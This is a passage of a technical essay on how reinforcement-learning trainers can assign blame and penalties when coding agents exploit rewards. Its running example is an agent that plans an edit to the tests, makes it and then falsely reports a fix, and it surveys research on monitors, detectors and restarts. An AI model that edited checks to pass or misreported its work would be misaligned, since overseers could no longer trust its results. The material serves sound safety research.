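Other methods penalize ordinary mistakes at individual steps, but a trainer can't simply reuse them for exploits. In *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent diagnoses errors in its own attempts, and each error lowers the reward for the step where it occurs. The penalty is larger for types of error that are more strongly associated with failure. Starting from the same model, this method scored 10.4 percentage points higher than another step-level method on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks.

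Reward exploits tend to occur in attempts that are scored as successes. Zhu and colleagues set the penalty to zero for any error type that isn't associated with failure, so editing the tests to make them pass reliably would go unpenalized. They also cap the total penalty below the gap between success and failure, so a flagged step in a passing attempt still scores higher than a legitimate step in a failing one. Both choices make sense if the final reward is trustworthy. But to penalize exploits, the trainer would have to set the penalty without relying on that reward.

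### Giving a negative reward at the step

The trainer could instead enter the −2 as a reward at step 25 and use reward-to-go. Without discounting, steps 1 to 25 of D would then have a return of $1 - 2 = -1$, and steps 26 to 40 would have a return of 1. If the trainer compares the four attempts at each step position, the returns up to step 25 are 1, 0, 0 and −1, and D's advantage is −1.41, the same as it would get from a whole-episode reward of −1. After step 25, the returns are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and D's advantage is +1.

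This fails to protect honest work, because the 24 honest steps before the edit get the full penalty. The steps after the edit, by contrast, are reinforced for a pass that depended on the edited tests.

It can still make sense to apply some of the penalty to earlier steps. Suppose that at step 20 the agent checked whether it could write to the test folder. Penalizing only the edit at step 25 changes what the agent does once it is about to cheat, but doesn't discourage it from looking for an opportunity. Reward-to-go can discourage that search and, over enough episodes, penalize it more than ordinary debugging, because the search leads to penalties more often. A discount factor reduces the penalty on earlier steps. At $\gamma = 0.95$, step 24 gets 95% of the penalty and step 1 gets 29%. But a step's distance from the edit is only a rough guide to its blame, so an honest step just before the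 edit still gets most of the penalty.

A critic, meaning a network that predicts future reward, can pass the blame back more selectively. *PiCA* (2026) describes a version for search agents. It places each step's reward on the step's last token and calculates the advantage of the whole step as

$$A_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction before that step. PiCA uses this to reward useful searches, but the formula works for penalties too. At first, a penalty at step 25 lowers only the advantage of step 25. As the critic learns that the agent often cheats from that situation, its prediction there falls, and so does the advantage of the step that led to it. A step that doesn't change the chance of cheating should get no blame. This depends on the critic predicting cheating well, which is hard if the agent rarely does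 it.

### Replacing the penalty with a local lesson

A penalty lowers the probability of what the model did without specifying what it should have done. Most of the lost probability goes to actions that were already likely. If the model's second most likely action was to write special cases for the test inputs, penalizing it for editing the tests makes those special cases more likely.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a method that gives the model a target instead. The trainers write a short hint about how the agent could have acted better at the faulty step and insert it into the context there. The same model, now with the hint in view, produces a new set of probabilities for each token. These serve as the teacher. The student is the model with its original context, and training moves its probabilities toward the teacher's by adding the loss

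$$L = \sum_{t \in \text{step}} D\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t),\ \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c_t, h)\bigr)$$

where $h$ is the hint and $D$ is a KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The sum covers only the faulty step. Ordinary RL on the whole episode continues alongside it.

In Cursor's example, the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and carries on. One error among hundreds of calls barely affects the final reward. The trainers insert a reminder that lists the available tools. The reminder makes the model less likely to call the wrong tool and more likely to call a valid replacement, and training teaches the model to do the same without the reminder.

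Cursor describes using the method for tool errors, coding style and communication, not for reward exploits, which it discusses separately. For instance, Composer 2.5 recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover type-checking cache and decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found these cases with monitoring agents.

The method could in principle apply to D. Suppose before step 25 the model would edit the tests with probability 0.6 and inspect the faulty function with probability 0.3. A hint to leave the tests alone and repair the source code might change these to 0.05 and 0.85. Training would then move most of the probability lost from editing the tests to inspecting the function. The trainer would also have to mask or penalize the edit, because otherwise the ordinary update would reinforce it with +1.

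This training can't make the model behave better than it does with the hint. In the METR test described earlier, adding "Please do not cheat" to the prompt left the rate of exploits at 80%. A teacher built from that hint would hardly differ from the student, so the student would learn little. A specific hint just before the edit may work better than a general request in the prompt, but Cursor's examples don't test this.

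More information in the hint can hurt training. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) found that showing the teacher a complete successful attempt could leave the trained model worse than the base model, because the teacher tended to copy the demonstration rather than make the right decision at the current step. The paper instead gives the teacher short feedback about the step. In one case, a tool call contained a placeholder where a real value belonged. A teacher given only the environment's response put most of the correction on the placeholder, while one given a diagnosis shifted it to the choice of tool, where the mistake began.

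Training can also teach the model what to do after a mistake. *PivotOPD* (2026) combines group-based RL with hints at the mistaken step, then has the hinted model write recovery responses for the steps that follow and trains on those. For D, this could mean teaching the agent to restore the original tests at step 26, which none of the penalties teaches directly. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole answers. The model revises an answer after feedback, and training teaches it to write the better version the first time.

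### Episode length and the size of the penalty

A local penalty can have the right sign and still be tiny. In its original form, GRPO averages the update over all the tokens in an episode. Suppose D contains 20,000 tokens, of which the edit takes up 200. The episode's advantage is +1 and the local penalty is −2, so each token in the edit gets

$$\frac{1 - 2}{20{,}000} = -0.00005.$$

If the trainer averages the penalty over the step's own 200 tokens instead, each of them gets

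$$\frac{1}{20{,}000} - \frac{2}{200} = -0.00995,$$

which is 199 times as much.

| Average for the penalty | Each token in the edit | All 200 tokens in the edit | All 19,800 other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the episode | −0.00005 | −0.01 | +0.99 |
| Over the step | −0.00995 | −1.99 | +0.99 |

The push is against the edit in both cases, because averaging over the episode shrinks the edit's positive credit as well as the penalty. But the same parameters determine how the model behaves at every step, so the small push against the edit competes with pushes from 19,800 other tokens. The size of this push also depends on the episode's length, which is irrelevant to the exploit. In an episode of 2,000 tokens, the same edit would get −0.0005 per token, ten times as much as in D.

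Averaging over the step fixes the total penalty at −2 however long the episode is. If the exploit is short, that penalty falls on very few tokens. A ten-token command would get −0.2 per token, and a false alarm on such a command would do correspondingly more harm.

Trainers already average in several other ways. Gao and colleagues average over the unmasked tokens in each episode. Zhu and colleagues average over all the agent's tokens in the batch, so a token's weight does not depend on the length of its own episode. Wang and colleagues average over the steps in each stage and then over the stages, so a flagged call in a stage of two steps counts ten times as much as one in a stage of 20. A penalty of −2 can therefore have very different effects in different training setups.

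The penalty itself can also depend on episode length. Zhu and colleagues base it on errors per step, since a simple count would favor short episodes. One error in 40 steps then draws twice the penalty of one error in 80, and an agent could reduce its penalty by adding harmless steps.

### How training exploits step-level signals

A signal about individual steps gives the agent something new to exploit. Wang and colleagues found this when they rewarded agents for completing stages of work. A language model judged some of the requirements, and agents could satisfy it with superficial actions. For instance, when a stage required repeated attempts at a fix, they could run the same test command several times.

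They penalized individual tool calls in response to this. Without the penalty, the number of repeated commands rose 66.8% above the base model's, and the score on SWE-bench Verified was 49.4%, compared with 56.0% with the penalty. They gave no bonus for clean calls, because an agent could collect it by making many pointless ones.

In *LongTraceRL*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a related problem with partial credit. They trained models to answer questions that required following a chain of facts through long documents. A correct answer earned 0.7, and mentioning the right people, places and things along the way earned up to 0.3 more. The average score over five benchmarks was 59.0 when only correct answers could earn the extra credit and 57.1 when wrong answers could earn it too.

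Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the model exploiting the reward by listing likely names from the documents instead of solving the problem. Their training curves only partly support this. The combined reward was higher when wrong answers could earn credit, but the formula alone would tend to raise it. The separate score for mentioning the right names was lower, which is odd if the model had learned to list them. The safer interpretation is that rewarding partial work in failed attempts weakened the incentive to get the answer right. Giving an agent a bonus for every step the monitor doesn't flag would carry the same risk, because it would reward long, unflagged attempts that never fix the bug.

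Changing the weights of tokens can destabilize training even if nobody adds a reward. In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave extra weight to tokens to which the model had assigned a probability below 0.1. This amounts to adding an unintended term to the training objective, which training then optimizes. They measured the effect by comparing the probabilities the model assigns when generating text with those it assigns when training. These should be identical but differ slightly because different software calculates them. An extra weight of 20% was enough to make the gap grow on a 30-billion-parameter model. Performance also fell with the altered weights and didn't recover.

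Random changes to the weights that averaged to zero did not have this effect. Similarly, if a monitor's false alarms fall on steps regardless of what the agent chose to do, the effect of a constant penalty on the gradient averages to zero, for the same reason that the effect of subtracting a baseline does. But if the monitor tends to flag unusual commands, the penalty steadily discourages them, including honest ones.

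Local penalties are probably less dangerous than the experiment suggests. Dong and colleagues changed the weight of every unlikely token throughout training, whereas a penalty on exploits may affect only a few steps in a few episodes. They also used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and found much slower growth in a model without that design. The risk should be greatest when the monitor flags many steps, or when the trainer averages the penalty over very short steps.

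## What to do with the final reward the exploit earned

A trainer who penalizes step 25 of D still has to decide what D's other 39 steps should receive. D's final reward of 1 came from edited tests, so it doesn't show whether those steps were good. The trainer can keep that reward, set it to zero, or leave D out of the group comparison. The table shows each option with the same penalty of −2 added to the advantage of step 25.

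| D's final reward | A | B and C | D's other 39 steps | Step 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Set to zero | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −2.58 |
| Left out of the comparison | +1.41 | −0.71 | 0 | −2 |

Suppose D searched for the test file at step 22 and reported at step 40 that it had fixed the bug. If the trainer keeps the reward, both steps get +1. Training then discourages the edit but reinforces the search that led to it and the false report that followed.

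Ordinary training on final rewards does little to correct false reports. Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *MiRL*, restarted agents at points where the base model had made a false claim about its tests. The base model made a false claim again in 26.7% of samples, and a model trained only on final rewards made one in 22.5%.

Zeroing the reward stops training from reinforcing the false report, but it also gives the 24 honest steps −0.58, which is the harm that a local penalty should avoid. Leaving D out gives those steps 0. On its own, leaving D out would let the agent escape a failure by cheating, as discarding does, but the −2 penalty should prevent that if it falls on the right step.

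Leaving D out seems the most sensible default when the trainer knows nothing about the honest work. But the first 24 steps may have brought D close to a repair, or they may have gone so badly that only a cheat could pass. The trainer needs some estimate of how good the work was to tell these cases apart.

### Scoring the work again

The easiest way to get an estimate is to restore the original tests and run them on D's final code. D's reward of 1 is genuine if the code passes; otherwise the reward is 0, as if the trainer had zeroed it.

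Rescoring takes only one more test run, but it helps the honest steps only if D also repaired the bug. This is probably uncommon, since an agent with a working repair gains little by editing the tests.

It can also give the wrong answer when later work depends on the exploit. Once the edited tests pass, D may stop working on the bug, so its final code reflects only 24 steps of work instead of the 40 it could have used. Or D may change the source code to match the edited tests, breaking a repair that worked at step 24. Running the original tests on the files as they stood at step 24 avoids this second problem, but a half-finished repair would still score 0.

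Some exploits change nothing that could be restored before rescoring. If D copied the real fix from the repository's history, its code would pass the original tests, and rescoring would still give a reward of 1.

### Cutting the episode before the exploit

The trainer can instead cut D after step 24 and train only on the earlier part, with a separate penalty for the edit. This removes everything that depended on the exploit, including the false report. It takes almost no extra work, but the shortened episode has no final reward, so the trainer has to choose one.

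Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, where an agent must earn reward without breaking some constraint, have studied a version of this. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, end the episode at the first violation and add a termination reward $r_e$. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an RL task.) An agent that breaks the constraint at step $h$ receives in total

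$$\sum_{t=1}^{h} r_t + r_e.$$

They prove that if $r_e$ is low enough, the best policy for this shortened task is also the best policy that never breaks the constraint. In a difficult maze with lava, their agent succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, while one standard method for constrained tasks succeeded in one trial and another in none. Their agent also had a network that summarized its recent steps, so early termination doesn't account for the whole difference.

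The condition on $r_e$ is a problem for D. A detected exploit gets a lower reward than an honest failure only if $r_e$ is negative, and GRPO would spread that negative reward over all 24 honest steps. In Sun and colleagues' formula, an agent keeps whatever reward it earned before the violation, but a coding agent that is rewarded only at the end of the episode has earned none by step 24.

Early termination also limits what the agent can learn. Sun and colleagues found that their agents visited only a small part of the environment, because no episode continued past a violation. *CaT* (2024), a paper on training legged robots, adds that an agent whose episodes always end at a violation never learns to recover from one. Its method instead cuts off future reward with a probability that grows with the size of the violation. If every coding episode ended when the agent edited the tests, the agent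 would similarly never practice restoring them.

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the work before a mistake. When a model gets a math problem wrong, a second model finds the first incorrect step. The steps before it, called the good prefix, receive a reward of 0.5, and everything afterwards receives 0. Compared with GRPO, this raised the average scores of three small models across eight math benchmarks from 33.7 to 35.4, from 36.6 to 38.0, and from 42.9 to 44.8.

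They also tested whether good prefixes are useful. The model had failed all 32 attempts on 8 of 30 competition problems, but it solved each of the 8 at least once when it continued from the good prefixes of those attempts. However, it continued from each prefix 32 times, which gave it up to 1,024 more tries per problem and weakens the evidence that the prefixes helped.

A trainer who applied this method only to flagged cheats would reward them. Suppose D's steps are equally long and its first 24 receive 0.5. D's average is then 0.3, and the group's mean is 0.325. The method subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so D's honest steps would get about +0.18, while the honest steps in B and C would get about −0.33. An agent that was likely to fail would do better by cheating and getting caught, unless the local penalty outweighed the difference.

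Liu and colleagues avoid this by rewarding the good prefix of every wrong answer. In the running example, that would require finding the first mistake in B and C, which is much harder than finding an edit to the tests. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, asked four language models to mark the first mistake in failed coding attempts, then restarted the agent before and after each marked step. For 66% of the labels, the agent's chance of success didn't fall at the marked step.

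Rewarding prefixes can also lead to a new exploit. In the math experiments, models learned to split their reasoning into more and smaller steps, so that more text came before the first incorrect one. The remedy was to give no reward for the last part of each good prefix. For D, that would mean rewarding perhaps the first 20 steps, which would also exclude the search at step 22.

### Resuming from the last honest step

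A more direct way to value the first 24 steps is to let the agent finish the task honestly from there. The trainer restores D's environment and context after step 24, samples $K$ new endings, and takes the average of their rewards:

$$\hat V(s_{24}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k)$$

Here $s_{24}$ is the state after step 24 and $R(\eta_k)$ is the final reward of ending $k$. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average, and sampling more endings makes it less noisy. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) used it to train language models on math problems. Sampling the endings slowed each training update, but the models reached the other methods' best scores in as little as a third of the total time.

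The trainer would replace D's reward of 1 with the estimate before calculating the group's advantages. D's resulting advantage would apply only to steps 1 to 24. The trainer would penalize the edit separately and mask the steps after it.

| New endings that pass | Reward used for D | Advantage of steps 1–24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.2 | −0.24 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.6 | +0.47 |
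| 10 of 10 | 1 | +1 |

Zeroing the reward is therefore right if the agent could never have finished honestly from step 24, and keeping it is right if the agent always would have. The average reward of A, B and C is one third, so the advantage turns positive once more than a third of the endings pass.

Ten endings of up to 16 steps each add up to 160 steps, as many as the four original attempts together. The resulting estimate is still rough. If six of the ten pass, the standard error is about 0.15, while Shen and colleagues report about 0.08 with 32 endings. They needed about 331 continuations per attempt, but they were measuring how the chance of success changed throughout the attempt. D needs an estimate at only one point. The extra steps are manageable if the monitor flags 2% of episodes, but if an exploit has spread to most episodes, the new endings would take up most of the training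 compute.

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) points out that such estimates require more computation as responses get longer. Restoring the starting point is also harder for agents. In a math problem, the trainer only has to feed the text back to the model. But a coding agent also changes files and installs packages, so if the trainer restores only the conversation, the agent may rely on a package that is no longer there.

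One solution is to rerun the recorded commands in a fresh environment. Tian and colleagues could rebuild only 219 of 640 starting points (34%) this way, because they required every command to return identical output. Shen and colleagues rebuilt 74% of attempts, perhaps partly because they ignored harmless differences such as timestamps.

Snapshots let an episode restart partway through without rerunning the earlier steps. In *SPROUT*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) save the whole filesystem and the agent's context after every step. This is enough to restore an attempt because their agents can't leave programs running in the background. They restart attempts from intermediate steps, and training on the results beat GRPO by an average of 13.9 percentage points on three coding benchmarks. Each training step also took 39.5% less time because the agent didn't have to repeat the early work. *CUA-Master*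 (2026) describes a similar system for agents that operate a computer's desktop, which returns to the last valid snapshot after a failure. Both systems could provide the restarts needed to estimate the value of the work before an exploit, though neither was designed for that.

Even with a perfect restart, the estimate depends on the conditions under which the new endings are run. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, 31% of continuations ran out of steps. If D had edited the tests at step 38, the new endings would have only three steps, and excellent work might appear worthless. The agent may also cheat again, and if the trainer counts those endings as failures, the estimate partly measures how often the agent cheats from that point. Locking the tests gives a better measure of the honest work.

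### Training on the new endings

The new endings can also serve as training data. Tian and colleagues start whole groups of attempts just before a recorded misbehavior and reward an attempt only if it passes the tests and avoids that misbehavior. In the test of false claims, this training reduced the misbehavior rate from 26.7% to 8.1%.

Under the stricter reward, every attempt in 42.2% of groups got zero, so the model learned nothing from those groups. The judge also reads only the first five steps after the restart, so it would miss any later false report. The result comes from a single training run on one 4-billion-parameter model.

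Training on new endings teaches the agent what to do at step 25 but doesn't by itself credit the first 24 steps. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) describes deliberately masking the restored steps. They come from saved attempts, so the current model didn't choose them, and without the mask they would be given the advantage of the new ending. A trainer could use the average reward of the new endings as the value of D's honest steps and also train on the endings as further attempts.

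The trainer uses the average score of the endings because the best score would overstate what D's work was worth. If each ending had a 20% chance of passing, at least one of ten would pass 89% of the time. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) describes resampling the end of a research agent's best attempt and adding the result to the group if it scores higher than the original. This is a reasonable way to find successes, but it would overstate the value of D's work in the same way.

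### Estimating the value of each step with TRACE

In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) estimate the value of partial work without sampling new endings. They train agents that answer research questions by searching and opening documents. After each tool call, they give the transcript so far to a frozen copy of the original model and measure the probability it assigns to the correct answer.

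Let $d_k$ be the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ tool calls, plus a small constant. This gap shrinks as the agent collects evidence. The value after $k$ calls, and the credit for call $k$, are

$$V_k = \log\frac{d_0}{d_k}, \qquad \delta_k = V_k - V_{k-1} = \log\frac{d_{k-1}}{d_k}.$$

Halving the gap always earns $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Reducing it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns only 0.02. The credits for the first 24 calls add up to $V_{24}$, so an agent can't raise the total by adding useless calls, and its later actions can't change that total.

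Each call also receives part of the credit for the next two, because a search often helps only when the agent opens a result. Tao and colleagues add this signal to the ordinary GRPO advantage with a weight of 0.2. The average score over four research benchmarks rose from 29.5 with GRPO to 34.0 for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 32.5 to 38.1 for a 30-billion-parameter model. On BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents, the smaller model went from 30.0 to 35.6. Rewarding the change in log-probability instead gave 32.4, which suggests that the logarithm of the gap helps, although each comparison rests on a single training run.

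TRACE could value the honest part of an exploited episode with one pass through a model. But the trainer would still have to decide what to do with the final reward, since it enters through the GRPO advantage. The method could also reward the exploit itself. If a research agent opened a leaked answer key at step 25, the correct answer would become almost certain, and that step might get the most credit in the episode. Steps 23 and 24 would get part of that credit, so the trainer would have to end the calculation at step 24.

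A coding agent's correct output may be a patch across several files, and many different patches can fix the same bug. Tao and colleagues doubt that the probability of one correct patch would reliably measure progress, and suggest using signals from running the code instead. The trainer could, for instance, count how many of the original tests pass after each step, but this would miss progress the agent makes by reading. In 35 of the 47 failed attempts that Shen and colleagues measured, the largest fall in the chance of success came at or before the agent's first edit, often when it adopted a wrong diagnosis. New endings can show whether a diagnosis is good or bad before the agent acts on it, which test results can't do.

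## Deciding which steps are to blame

The responses so far have mostly treated step 25 of episode D, the edit to the tests, as the whole exploit and the 24 steps before it as honest. Suppose instead that the agent finds the test file at step 12 and goes back to debugging. At step 20, after several failed repairs, it writes in its reasoning that it will change the tests if the next repair fails too. That repair fails, so the agent edits the tests at step 25. At step 40 it reports that it has fixed the bug. A monitor that watches for changes to test files will flag step 25, but the agent chose the edit at step 20.

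### How early an exploit begins

Real exploits often build up in this way. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) had annotators review 456 agent runs and mark when the agent started looking around, first attempted an exploit and first succeeded. Agents usually started looking around early. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run and the median first success 76% of the way, or around steps 24 and 30 of a 40-step episode. Many exploits also combined several weaknesses. Most often, the agent first took control of something the scoring code relied on, then used it to influence the reward.

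The cause of an exploit can also come before any visible sign of it in the record. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none of which involved cheating. They derived a measure of "task badness" from the average difference in the model's activations between the two kinds of story, as Wu and Tang did for their shortcut direction. They then gave the model coding tasks with contradictory tests, which no honest solution could pass. In runs where the model cheated, task badness rose over the ten turns before the model first edited the tests and fell sharply afterwards. Task badness in these runs began to differ from that in honest failures about five turns before the edit.

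Subtracting this direction from the activations reduced cheating on one task from 97% to 39%. The model still identified the tests as impossible, but it kept trying honest repairs for longer. The state therefore seems to be part of the cause, but a trainer can't use it to decide which step to penalize. In 73% of the runs without cheating, the measure at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, it didn't separate cheating from honest failure at all. The measure also rises when honest repairs fail, and that rise doesn't justify penalizing them.

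Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, found a signal even earlier. They deleted each action from a run in turn and measured how much their detector's score changed. In runs with exploits, about 54% of the total change came from actions in the first fifth of the run. But the prompts in those runs told the agents to cheat, so the intention may have been there from the start.

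### Narrow, wide and backward penalties

Suppose the trainer leaves D's final reward out of the group comparison, so that every step of D starts at 0, and adds a penalty of −2. The trainer can apply the penalty to the edit alone, to steps 12 through 40, or to the edit and all earlier steps by using reward-to-go.

| Steps of D | Narrow: step 25 | Wide: steps 12–40 | Reward-to-go, $\gamma = 1$ | Reward-to-go, $\gamma = 0.95$ |
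|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–11: honest debugging | 0 | 0 | −2 | −0.58 to −0.98 |
| 12: finds the test file | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1.03 |
| 13–19: honest debugging | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1.08 to −1.47 |
| 20: plans the edit | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1.55 |
| 21–24: one last honest repair | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1.63 to −1.90 |
| 25: edits the tests | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 26–39: tidies the code | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 40: reports success | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

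Penalizing only the exploit step leaves the honest work unpenalized, but also the plan and the false report. Suppose the agent plans an edit in half of its attempts and carries out 90% of those plans, so that it cheats in 45% of attempts. Penalizing only the edit might reduce the share of plans carried out to 10%, which would reduce cheating to 5% of attempts. But half the attempts would still contain the plan, and an agent that has just decided to get around the tests may turn to another exploit, such as writing special cases for the test inputs. Ordinary training might eventually discourage the plan if attempts that contain it pass less often.

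The wide penalty covers the plan and the false report, but it also falls on 25 steps that had nothing to do with the exploit. Even finding the test file may have been innocent. When Belenky and colleagues trained a detector without the agents' reasoning, most of the exploits it missed consisted of listing, reading and searching files, which looked just like honest work. A wide penalty would often penalize these ordinary commands and could make the agent worse at exploring a codebase.

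Reward-to-go penalizes the plan at step 20 but not the false report, and it also penalizes the honest work before the edit. With discounting, the last honest repair, at steps 21 to 24, gets a larger penalty than the plan.

The restarts described in the previous section could give a better estimate of blame. Let $q_t$ be the share of new endings that contain the exploit when the agent resumes after step $t$. The blame for step $t$ is then

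$$b_t = q_t - q_{t-1}.$$

If this share is 10% after step 11, 15% from step 12 to step 19, and 85% from step 20 to step 24, then finding the file gets 0.05 of the blame, the plan gets 0.70, the edit gets 0.15, and the honest steps in between get none. This estimate requires the tests to stay editable in the new endings.

This would require running ten endings from each of five points: just before and after step 12, just before and after step 20, and just before step 25. That could take 1,140 steps, about seven times as many as the four original attempts took.

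### Judging responsibility with ECHO

Having a language model judge the record takes fewer resources. In *Of Errors and Echoes*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this approach in ECHO, a method designed for agents that use tools. In their example, a user asks for item A and wants to pay by gift card. The agent selects item B, checks its stock, and continues with B even after seeing that the item is wrong. It then switches back to A but pays by credit card.

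ECHO sorts such steps into four types of event:

| Event | What the agent does | In the shopping example | Possible equivalent in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| New error | Breaks a requirement despite having the information to avoid it | Selects B; pays by credit card | Edits the tests |
| Inherited consequence | Carries an earlier error forward before it can see the problem | Checks B's stock | Trusts the edited tests after losing the edit from its context |
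| Missed correction | Sees an error it could fix and leaves it | Continues with B | Keeps working without restoring the tests |
| Successful correction | Repairs the error, with evidence that the repair worked | Switches back to A | Restores the tests |

New errors and missed corrections get a penalty, successful corrections can get credit, and inherited consequences get neither. The false report at step 40 could be another new error if the task requires honest reporting.

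The plan at step 20 doesn't fit these types well, because the agent hasn't broken any requirement yet. ECHO traces a problem back to the action that introduced it, which in D is probably the edit. It would therefore help more when a monitor flags a late symptom, such as the false report, than when a monitor flags the edit but misses the plan.

The judge first reads the whole episode to propose events and work out how errors spread. It then assesses up to eight actions separately, seeing only what the agent could see when it took each one. This prevents the judge from blaming an agent for not knowing information that appeared later. For example, if D had found the test file while looking for the bug, the edit 13 steps later shouldn't make that search an error. Two of the eight actions are ones the judge didn't propose, included to check for missed errors.

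Human annotators also check a sample of the judge's decisions. The trainer uses a category of decision only if it has at least 50 checked examples and the upper confidence bound on its error rate is at most 10%.

To avoid counting the same damage twice, Diao and colleagues divide each consequence equally among the decisions responsible for it. A consequence has size $M_c = \omega_f s_c$, where $\omega_f$ is the weight of the broken requirement and $s_c$ is 1/2 for reversible damage and 1 for final damage. The weights of all requirements sum to one. Before further scaling, an error $e$ has weight

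$$\hat\ell_e = \kappa\,\iota_e + (1-\kappa)\sum_c M_c\,a_{ec}.$$

Here $a_{ec}$ is the decision's share of the consequence, $\iota_e$ is 1 if the decision was a distinct mistake, and $\kappa$ is 0.25. Suppose the task has four equally weighted requirements, one of which is to leave the tests alone. If the edit stays in place and only step 25 is responsible, the edit has weight $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.25 \approx 0.44$. If the agent also missed a chance to restore the tests, the two decisions split the consequence, and the edit's weight falls to about 0.34. Without this rule, the trainer could penalize D for the full consequence again at later steps that left the edited tests in place.

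After scaling, the penalties in one episode add up to at most 0.5. If the judge isn't sure it has found every source of a problem, it leaves half the consequence unassigned.

An agent that gets credit for repairs could break something just to fix it. Diao and colleagues therefore limit the credit for repairing a self-made error to half of the penalty for causing it. If the penalty for editing the tests is 0.2, the credit for restoring them is at most 0.1, so doing both still leaves a net penalty of at least 0.1. The limit applies to the combined credit for partial repairs, but not to repairs of problems that the agent didn't cause.

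The limit doesn't guarantee that training makes errors rarer, because the same parameters influence both causing errors and repairing them. Diao and colleagues give a small counterexample in which one parameter $\theta$ controls both. The agent makes an error with probability $\sigma(\theta)$ and repairs it with probability $\sigma(H\theta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $H$ is a constant. With a penalty of $D$ for the error and a credit of $\eta D$ for the repair, the update at $\theta = 0$ is

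$$-\frac{D}{4} + \frac{\eta D H}{8}.$$

At the paper's setting of $\eta = 0.5$, the update is positive whenever $H$ is above 4, which makes errors more likely even though each repaired error still reduces the reward. Similarly, giving a coding agent credit for restoring tests might make it more likely to change them in the first place.

ECHO adds these penalties and credits through a separate local objective. It averages each action's correction over that action's tokens, then sums these averages across actions, so a long episode doesn't dilute the penalty. ECHO clips the local objective and the ordinary one separately. Clipping is the usual limit on how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability.

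Like a penalty added to a step's advantage, the local objective still works when every episode in the group has the same final reward. But ECHO doesn't change the final reward, so the trainer still needs one of the responses from the previous section.

### How well ECHO works

Diao and colleagues trained 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on 92 customer-service tasks, with Kimi-K2.6 Thinking as the judge. ECHO scored highest on five of six tool-use benchmarks at both sizes. The table gives scores in percent for the larger model.

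| Benchmark | Before training | Best other method | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-v3 Multi-Turn | 28.9 | 43.7 | 49.2 |
| BFCL-v4 | 41.6 | 55.7 | 56.9 |
| τ-bench | 36.7 | 49.1 | 50.6 |
| τ²-Bench | 26.4 | 40.2 | 40.6 |
| ToolSandbox | 59.7 | 68.9 | 74.4 |
| ACEBench-Agent | 60.0 | 60.7 | 60.1 |

The other methods differ in more than how they assign blame, so the ablations are more useful here. On τ²-Bench, ECHO scored 9.5 points higher than training on the final reward alone. A simpler rule that penalized only the first error achieved about 70% of that improvement, scoring 2.8 points below ECHO. On BFCL-v3, the best simple rule penalized every error and achieved about half of ECHO's 8.8-point improvement. On both benchmarks, scores dropped the most when ECHO no longer judged actions without hindsight, and the least when it no longer limited repair credit.

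These benchmarks test tool-use errors, such as passing a wrong argument or skipping a required step. Diao and colleagues did not test ECHO on reward exploits, which differ from these errors in at least two important ways. An ordinary error tends to lower the final reward, so the two training signals usually agree, but an exploit raises it. The judge takes its requirements from the task's instructions and tool descriptions, so it might not count an exploit as an error if neither rules it out.

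Even a perfect reading of one record can't always determine which step is to blame. Diao and colleagues note that when an episode with two errors fails, either error alone might have caused the failure, or both might have been necessary. They split the blame equally as a convention. The same problem arises in D, because the record doesn't show whether the agent would have edited the tests without the plan at step 20.

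### Learning to cheat from honest answers

A 2025 experiment tested whether a model can learn to cheat from examples that contain no cheating. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that required a special case for the wrong one, and it did so 28% of the time. The researchers then sampled ten answers per problem, kept only honest ones, and checked the set by hand, which left 146 examples.

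Training the model on these examples with the original prompt made it cheat less. Removing the encouragement to cheat from the prompt before training made the model cheat more than it had before, on new problems of the same kind. GPT-4o also cheated more after training without the encouragement. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less, but still more than when they were trained with the original prompt.

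According to the researchers, training reinforced the reasoning that came before the honest answers. That reasoning mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, included a stated intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In some examples, the model considered a special case before writing a correct solution. With the encouraging prompt removed, training taught the model to reason this way without being asked.

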